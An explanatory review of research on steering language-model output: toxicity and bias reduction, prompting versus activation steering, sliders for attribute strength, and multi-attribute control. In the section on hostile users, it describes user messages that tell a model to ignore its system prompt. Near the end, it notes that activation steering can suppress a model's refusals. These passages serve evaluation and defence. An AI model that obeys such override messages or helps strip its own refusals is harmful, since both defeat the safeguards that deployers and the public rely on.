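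4. The controller reduces the ordinary probabilities of those tokens, rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, and chooses the next token from the result.

The new probability is

*p*new(*w*|*x*) ∝ *s*(Δ) · *p*(*w*|*x*), where *s*(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0 and exp(λΔ) if Δ < 0.

The constant λ sets how strongly the method penalises words that the introduction makes likelier. Suppose "good", "long" and "awful" ordinarily have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an introduction announcing rude language changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Only "awful" has become likelier, so with λ = 10 its ordinary probability is multiplied by exp(10 × (0.2 − 0.4)) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, and the other two are left alone. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03, with "good" and "long" still in a ratio of five to three.

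The formula has little effect on rare words because it uses the difference between two probabilities rather than a ratio, which DExperts uses. If the introduction raises a slur's probability tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, even λ = 100 reduces its ordinary probability by only about 9%.

Schick and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler approach of asking for text that is *not* racist, because language models of the time handled negation badly. They also point out that a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with race, so the instruction would change the text's topic.

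On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text, self-debiasing against six attributes at once reduced the share of toxic continuations by GPT-2 XL from 61.1% to 45.7% with λ = 10 and to 29.5% with λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 and 21.4, respectively. For a sample of 100 prompts, human judges rated 39.0% of continuations toxic without steering and 19.7% with λ = 100, and they found the steered text slightly more fluent.

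To measure stereotyping, the researchers used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that are nearly identical except that one is more stereotyped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. The three models, two versions of BERT and one of RoBERTa, fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Each cell gives the score before and after self-debiasing.

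| Type of bias | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 61.9 | 73.0 → 58.7 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |
| All nine types | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |

The overall score improved on all three models, but the score for sexual orientation got worse on each of them. The researchers steered against each type of bias separately, so this was not a side effect of steering against another type. They suspect the test sentences are the cause. In one pair, the first sentence calls gay men untrustworthy and the second makes the same claim about straight men. Both are discriminatory, so the controller may suppress either. Some categories also contain only a few dozen pairs, which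 makes changes of a few points uncertain.

### A standard the model supplies

With self-debiasing, the user writes the description, but how the model interprets it depends on the model's training. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether texts contained toxic language, threats and so on. The largest model, an 11-billion-parameter T5, matched Perspective API's labels 87.3% of the time. GPT-2 XL matched them 72.7% of the time, and the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. Perspective API also makes mistakes, so matching its labels doesn't guarantee that a model is correct.

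A model can suppress only the words it associates with the description of the unwanted attribute. If it has learned from the web to associate African American English (AAE) with rudeness, a prompt that introduces the text as rude will make AAE words more likely, and the controller will then suppress them, which is the same error a classifier makes. Schick and colleagues did not test dialects, so this risk is unconfirmed, though Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based control to show the same kind of bias.

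Self-debiasing also seems to work better when the model has been trained on offensive text. Schick and colleagues suggest this is why RoBERTa, which was trained on more web pages than BERT, improved most. Filtering the training data could therefore weaken self-debiasing. In the DeepMind experiments, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's activations fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after the strictest filtering.

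Schick and colleagues defend the approach because it lets users, not only the developer, decide what to avoid. A crime writer could allow violence but still suppress slurs, and anti-hate groups could write descriptions that reflect local knowledge. They also warn against using it as the only safeguard. Their defence is a good answer to who chooses the rule, but it leaves open how the model will interpret it.

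### Polite agreement with an offensive remark

In conversation, a reply can be harmless on its own and still endorse something offensive. *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (Qian and Yan, 2022) gives an example in which a user threatens to kill some people again, and a model steered toward safe replies answers "Sounds like fun".

Qian and Yan steered DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations. The support score in the table is a classifier's estimate of how much a reply agrees with the user.

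| Method | Support, offensive remarks | Support, other remarks | Toxicity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT alone | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.156 |
| One prefix trained on safe replies | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.158 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.324 | 0.355 | 0.157 |
| Classifier first, then prefixes | 0.315 | 0.403 | 0.173 |
| Qian and Yan's method | 0.225 | 0.262 | 0.157 |

Ordinary prefixes increased agreement with offensive remarks and hardly changed toxicity. This may be partly because the prefix training left out neutral replies, since the steered models both agreed and disagreed more often than before. The method that first classified the user's remark did no better. Its classifier was right only 78.7% of the time, and its toxicity prefix had learned a tendency to agree.

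Qian and Yan's method makes the control depend on the remark the model is answering. A trained "meta prefix" and the frozen model process the remark to produce a second prefix, which the controller adds to the toxicity prefix before the model replies. One contrastive loss separates the prefixes for supporting and not supporting an offensive remark. Another requires the prefix for an acceptable reply to differ between offensive and inoffensive remarks, which keeps the model from disagreeing regardless of the remark. Without this second loss, perplexity rose from 157 to 455, and the model disagreed with inoffensive remarks more often.

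The improvement over plain DialoGPT is small, from 0.253 to 0.225, and no human judges confirmed it. The increase with the ordinary prefixes is more important, because the toxicity score alone would not have shown it.

### Languages other than English

The dialect problem is larger across languages. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report that safety training transfers unevenly from English to other languages. They cite a test of prompts in 17 languages in which toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less training data.

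Plug-in controllers need data in the right language too. DExperts, for instance, needs an expert and an anti-expert trained on text in that language. Dan and colleagues consider these impractical to build at scale for languages with few resources. A direction inside the model may combine toxicity with emotional intensity or group identity, and it may not work reliably across scripts. Some developers translate the text into English, detoxify it and translate it back, but translation can add or hide toxicity and remove culturally important nuances.

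Detoxification can carry over from one language to another, but how well depends on the resources available for the languages, and it may lower the quality of non-English text. Dan and colleagues therefore recommend steering during generation as an extra safeguard alongside data filtering, safety training and moderation. They ran no experiments, and the studies they cite use different models and classifiers, so we can't tell from their survey how much worse a particular controller would do in, say, Amharic than in English.

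### Does correcting one bias worsen another?

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models with up to seven billion parameters. Each time, they tried to reduce one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. One method finds a direction *v* of length one from contrasting pairs such as "He is" and "She is", then removes it from the activations near the end of the model:

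*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

Another method does this at the last five layers, a third uses an instruction, and a fourth edits the weights.

The test, StereoSet, offers the model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated sentence. Its main score combines coherence *C*, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a related sentence to the unrelated one, with *S*, the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype:

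score = *C* · min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the comparisons. But a lower score doesn't always mean more bias. If steering reduces *S* from 60 to 55 and *C* from 90 to 78, the score falls from 72 to 70.2, even though the model has become less stereotyped.

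The methods also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Removing a direction near the end of the model made it less stereotyped in only 35% of runs, removing it at five layers did so in 42.5%, and the instruction did so in 45%. A change with random effects would do so about half the time. Editing the weights succeeded in 72.5% of runs, though the editor had trained on StereoSet examples. The experiments therefore show that these interventions often do damage, but they are weaker evidence that a successful correction must cause harm elsewhere. The religion scores, where side effects were largest in both directions, come from only 78 examples.

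In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) first reduced gender bias in three models of seven or eight billion parameters by training them with DPO, which is not a plug-in method. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions such as which of two teachers is a good preschool teacher. When the text doesn't give enough information to decide, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

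Average accuracy rose on every type of bias, by 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5, though some of Mistral's gain came from giving more answers in the required format. But on questions that didn't give enough information to answer, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly on all three models, and accuracy for sexual orientation and disability also fell on Llama. The models were picking a person when they should have declined to answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether they picked the stereotyped person, so the drop is evidence of a harmful side effect but not necessarily of stronger stereotypes.

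The measured effect of steering on bias also depends on how answers are scored. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), several of the effects reversed when answers were scored by their summed log-probabilities. The paper also warns that whether a question can be answered may confound bias scores for steered models.

*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports better results for steering, with effects between 0 and 0.09 across ten types of bias on Llama-3.1-8B and none getting worse. These gains are reported separately for each type, so a vector for one type could still worsen another. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) also claims success, but its examples show that avoiding a stereotype is not enough. Steering changed the continuation of "Women are not suitable for" to "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be."

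## Are controllers still needed when models follow instructions?

GPT-2 rarely gave a polite answer when asked for one, so researchers built controllers. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, and a user who wants politeness can now ask for it. Prompting requires no labelled texts, second model or access to the weights. In the Lorandi and Belz re-test, a prompted Llama 2 from 2023 came within two points of the best specialised system on sentiment, though it was far behind on topic. Current models follow instructions much better than Llama 2 did, so prompting probably works better today than it did in the re-test.

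### The same concepts, prompted and steered

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, taken from automatically generated descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The concepts range from the Golden Gate Bridge to code with syntax errors.

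For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the unsteered model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The fine-tuned models and most of the steering vectors were built from these examples. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction. Each method was then used to work the concept into answers to ten everyday requests. Five were used to choose the steering strength, and the other five counted towards the result.

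A language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the request (*r*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*).

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't make up for nonsense by mentioning the concept more often.

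| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting only tied with the best fine-tuning method on the small model, but it was far ahead on the larger one because it improved much more with model size than any other method did. The difference of averages, the standard way to compute a steering vector, scored less than a quarter as much as prompting on the larger model.

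The benchmark covers only part of what users want from control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the benchmark's concepts are often very narrow and not organised by subject. Mentioning a bridge is also easy to request in words, which favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only through relevance and fluency, so it would miss a loss of safety or knowledge.

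### Does the ranking hold?

Better training has narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors and small added weights on pairs of responses, one with the concept (*y*⁺) and one without (*y*⁻). Their loss applies the same logistic curve as DPO to

(β / |*y*⁺|) · log *p*(*y*⁺) − (1 / |*y*⁻|) · log *p*(*y*⁻),

where |*y*| is the length of a response and β is larger when the unsteered model finds *y*⁺ improbable. A second term removes the concept's direction from the activations and rewards the ordinary response instead. Unlike DPO, the loss doesn't hold the model close to its original behaviour. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable for the original model, so staying close to it would defeat the purpose.

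The best versions scored about 0.80 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, ahead of the prompt's 0.70 and 0.73 on the two sets of concepts. The prompt still led on larger models, scoring 1.08 against 0.89 at 9 billion parameters and 1.55 against 1.27 at 27 billion.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark also treated sparse autoencoders unfairly, because many of the automatic feature descriptions were poor. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to the published LoRA result but still scored below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

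The strongest challenge to the ranking comes from attributes other than topics. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called CCS. It takes the difference between the average activation for the wanted concept and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the part that lies in directions along which texts with the wanted concept vary more than the others do. This removes some accidental differences, such as a topic that happens to be common in the examples. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the first column out of 2 and the others out of 100.

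| Method | AxBench concepts | Truthful and informative | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of averages | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting won on the AxBench concepts and lost everywhere else. The same pattern held on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though on Qwen prompting lost on personality by only 85.8 to 86.3.

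The comparison favours CCS because Xenos and colleagues tuned its settings for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." On the truthfulness test, Gemma did worse with the prompt than with no prompt at all, so a better-written one might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also had 23 people rate 296 answers. The ratings confirmed CCS's lead over other steering methods, but none of the rated answers came from prompting.

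### Long conversations and hostile users

A system prompt comes at the start of a conversation, and its influence can weaken as the conversation grows, whereas a steering vector acts on every new token with the same strength. Xenos and colleagues compared the two in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B about five concepts. The share of replies that were fluent and still expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with CCS. Acting on every token isn't enough by itself, since a steering vector computed as a plain difference of averages started at 36% and fell to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself.

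Users can also try to override a system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with instructions to keep something out of the answers. With cooperative users, a prompt suppressed unwanted concepts better than the researchers' trained vector did (1.26 against 1.03 out of 2 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma). The researchers then chose 20 rules that a program could check and wrote user messages telling the model to ignore its system prompt. On this test, the prompt scored 0.28, or 0.14 when it came after the user's message, while the vector scored 0.73.

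The attacks worked better on larger models, which follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore earlier ones. This is a good reason to want a controller that isn't text, at least for restrictions that users have a motive to remove. But the advantage depends on the attack. When the user's message contained many examples of rules being broken, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the message, though that placement tended to reveal the system prompt's contents.

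### How much of an attribute?

Users often want a text to be slightly funnier or much less formal, but words like "slightly" are vague. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* turns such phrases into sliders. For each new token, the model computes probabilities with and without the phrase, and the controller combines them with the formula that *DIAL* uses for its training targets. The slider sets the phrase's strength from 0 (no effect) to 3. With several sliders, the controller adds their effects on the log-probabilities.

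The researchers compared the sliders with prompts that stated a number, such as "formality: 2/7". They used 100 writing requests and 30 combinations of preferences, and GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each attribute came through, from 1 to 7. With perfect control, raising a setting by one level would raise the rating by one. The average rise was 0.61 with sliders and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt. GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. Prompts with a carefully worded description of each level might also have worked better than those with a bare number.

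In a second test, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts with the sliders or an ordinary chat. Their texts met an average of 3.61 out of four preferences with the sliders and 3.31 with the chat. The gain may not come entirely from the formula, because the slider system also highlighted the words each setting affected and kept a map of earlier versions. For choices such as the number of paragraphs, the system only rewrote the prompt.

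### Two attributes at once

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can set two attributes independently in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They asked three models to write arguments, stories and descriptions of data at five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4, with 75 examples of each task. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs and ranked them. The score is the rank correlation between the requested and judged order, which is 1 for a perfect order, 0.9 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and about 0 if the prompt has no effect.

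The table gives the scores for stories. Humour is paired with persuasiveness, and clarity with politeness. The first number in each cell is the score when the prompt requests only that attribute, and the second is the score when the prompt also requests a random level of the paired attribute.

| Attribute | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
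| Persuasiveness | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |

Every score fell, but how much depended heavily on the model. Qwen, the best model tested, could be funny and persuasive at once with little loss, so the paper's title overstates the problem for that model. Clarity was the hardest attribute to combine with another.

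Varying the second attribute at random may also confuse the judge, who has to rank five texts for humour when they also differ in persuasiveness. Labroo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the second attribute fixed. Llama still scored only 0.36 for humour and Gemma 0.35 for clarity, so most of the loss in these cases comes from the models' writing rather than the judge's ranking.

These results show a weakness of prompts, but they don't show that controllers do better, because the study didn't test any. Older controllers had the same difficulty in the re-test, where the best system got both sentiment and topic right in only 54% of its texts.

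### Attributes that conflict

Some requests pull in opposite directions, such as a story that is both joyful and frightening. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, built a system for such cases from copies of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on one attribute. It first writes a draft, drawing each token from a weighted geometric mean of the copies' probabilities:

*p*(*v*) ∝ Πᵢ *qᵢ*(*v*)^(λᵢ/Λ),

where *qᵢ* is the distribution of copy *i*, λᵢ is the importance the user gives that attribute, and Λ is the sum of these weights. If the joyful copy gives "laughed" a probability of 0.4 and the frightening copy gives it 0.1, equal weights produce 0.2 before rescaling.

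Classifiers then score the draft, and another Llama 2 turns the scores into rewriting instructions, such as a request to increase joy slightly and keep the rest. The system tries to lower a total error,

*E* = Σ αᵢ · |score − target| + Σ βⱼ · |score − previous score|.

The first sum measures how far each requested attribute is from its target. The second penalises changes to attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone.

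In the conflict test, each story had to score 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy. In the overlap test, it had to score 0.7 for both romance and love, which tend to rise together. Drift is the average change in attributes that nobody asked to change.

| Method | Error, conflict | Drift, conflict | Error, overlap | Drift, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
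| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

C3TG's advantage was largest where the attributes conflicted. On ordinary combinations in the same collection of stories, its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 89.5% for the prompt. The gap was wider on a second collection, where C3TG reached 85.6% and the prompt 80.0%.

C3TG needs both of its stages. On the first collection, accuracy was 65.2% without the rewriting and 59.4% without the controlled draft, both far below the plain prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the second figure to the rewriting being unstable unless it starts from a good draft. They don't specify in the main text whether the classifiers that measured the error also guided the rewriting. If they did, the system was optimising the score it was tested on.

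### A classifier can be satisfied by a useless signal

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, show that a controller can fail badly even when its own classifier indicates success. They studied concept-bottleneck models, in which an encoder compresses a text into a short list of numbers called the code. Each part of the code represents one attribute, and a classifier predicts that attribute from it. A generator learns to write a text from its code.

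During training, the codes come from real texts. A user who wants a new text has only a list of attributes, so something must supply a code for them. Classifier inversion searches for the code that makes the classifiers most confident that every attribute is right:

*z** = argmin over *z* of Σₐ −log *p*(*cₐ* | *zₐ*),

where *cₐ* is the wanted value of attribute *a* and *zₐ* is its part of the code.

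Suppose a code is a single number, real positive reviews have codes between 1 and 3, and the classifier's probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). At *z* = 2 the probability is 0.88, and at *z* = 10 it is 0.99995. The search therefore selects 10 over 2, although the generator has never received such a code and may produce anything.

The main test used restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Guessing would be right 42.5% of the time on average. Inversion's accuracy was between 41.5% and 46.9% on four models, even though the search had made the classifiers confident and the training measurements had looked good. Many texts were loops of repeated words, and a language-model judge found no fluent review among 20 samples.

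The inverted codes were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the average training code, compared with about 1 for a real review. In the last layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the resulting change was 85 times as large as the activation it modified.

Two fixes support this explanation. One penalizes unusual codes during the search, and the other replaces the search with a small network that predicts the average code for each combination of attributes.

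| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124M (%) | Llama 3.2, 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Inversion with a penalty | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Predicted average | 67.7 | 81.7 |

The average code works even better than the code of a real review with the right attributes, because a real review's code also contains details specific to that review. Codes varied by 0.43 per dimension within a combination of attributes, while the averages of different combinations varied by only 0.33. Averaging removes most of the variation within a combination and keeps the variation between combinations.

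Bing and Shao limit their claim to concept-bottleneck models. PPLM also follows a classifier's gradient, but two constraints keep its output close to ordinary text, and the failure of inversion without such constraints suggests how much they matter. With GPT-2 Medium, Bing and Shao's repaired system reached 61.5% on a combination absent from training, compared with 68.7% for the best published method. PPLM and FUDGE had scored 42.5% and 41.7% on the same benchmark, no better than guessing.

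Text produced with a controller needs to be tested by a separate judge, because the controller's internal score might hide a failure. Prompting can fail too, but it has no such score.

### Beside preference training and output filters

Preference training, system prompts, controllers and output filters act at different points, so a deployed system can use all four. Preference training sets the model's default behaviour for every user. Changing that default takes another round of training, which can introduce unintended behaviour, such as OLMo 3's sycophancy. A system prompt adapts the model to one application within minutes. An output filter checks the finished text regardless of how the model produced it, but it can only reject a text or choose among several, so most of the generated text is discarded if the model rarely produces what the user wants.

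A controller changes what the model writes without retraining it, and a developer can switch it on for a single request or vary its strength. The evidence favours controllers for adjusting the degree of an attribute, for long conversations and for restrictions that users try to override. When the text only needs to include a subject, a prompt is simpler and works better. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

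The same directions may be more useful for recognising an attribute than for producing it. In a second AxBench test, Wu, Arora and colleagues measured how often each method scored a text with the concept higher than a text without it. The difference of averages did so 94% of the time and a prompted language model 93%. The direction needs only one dot product per token, on activations the model has already computed, so it could be a fast first check that passes suspicious texts to a slower filter. Xenos and colleagues caution that their own directions still need separate tests of how reliable they are for monitoring.

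### Who can attach a controller?

Access to the model often decides the question before quality does.

| What the service or software exposes | What a user can apply |
|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts, a choice among several outputs, a separate filter |
| Logits or token probabilities | FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts, sliders |
| Activations and weights | PPLM, CoCon, trained prefixes, steering vectors, fine-tuning |

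The slider prototype needed two models for this reason. It sends the user's prompt to GPT-5.3 through OpenAI's interface to find the adjustable phrases, but writes the text with Qwen3-8B, an open model whose logits the software can change. People who use a closed model through a text-only interface can't apply CCS or any other steering vector, even where it would work better than their prompt.

Anyone with an open model and suitable hardware can use all the methods in the table. That includes people who want to remove safeguards. Xenos and colleagues note that changing a model's activations can also suppress its refusals.

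Companies have full access to their own closed models and can steer them. The best-known example is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude from 2024, which Wu, Yu and colleagues cite as a case of drastic steering. Anthropic strengthened one sparse-autoencoder feature until Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers. That was a public demonstration, while IBM's steering toolkit and the neuron experiments by Anthropic's researchers are research. These examples show that companies can build and study controllers, but not that a commercial product depends on one.
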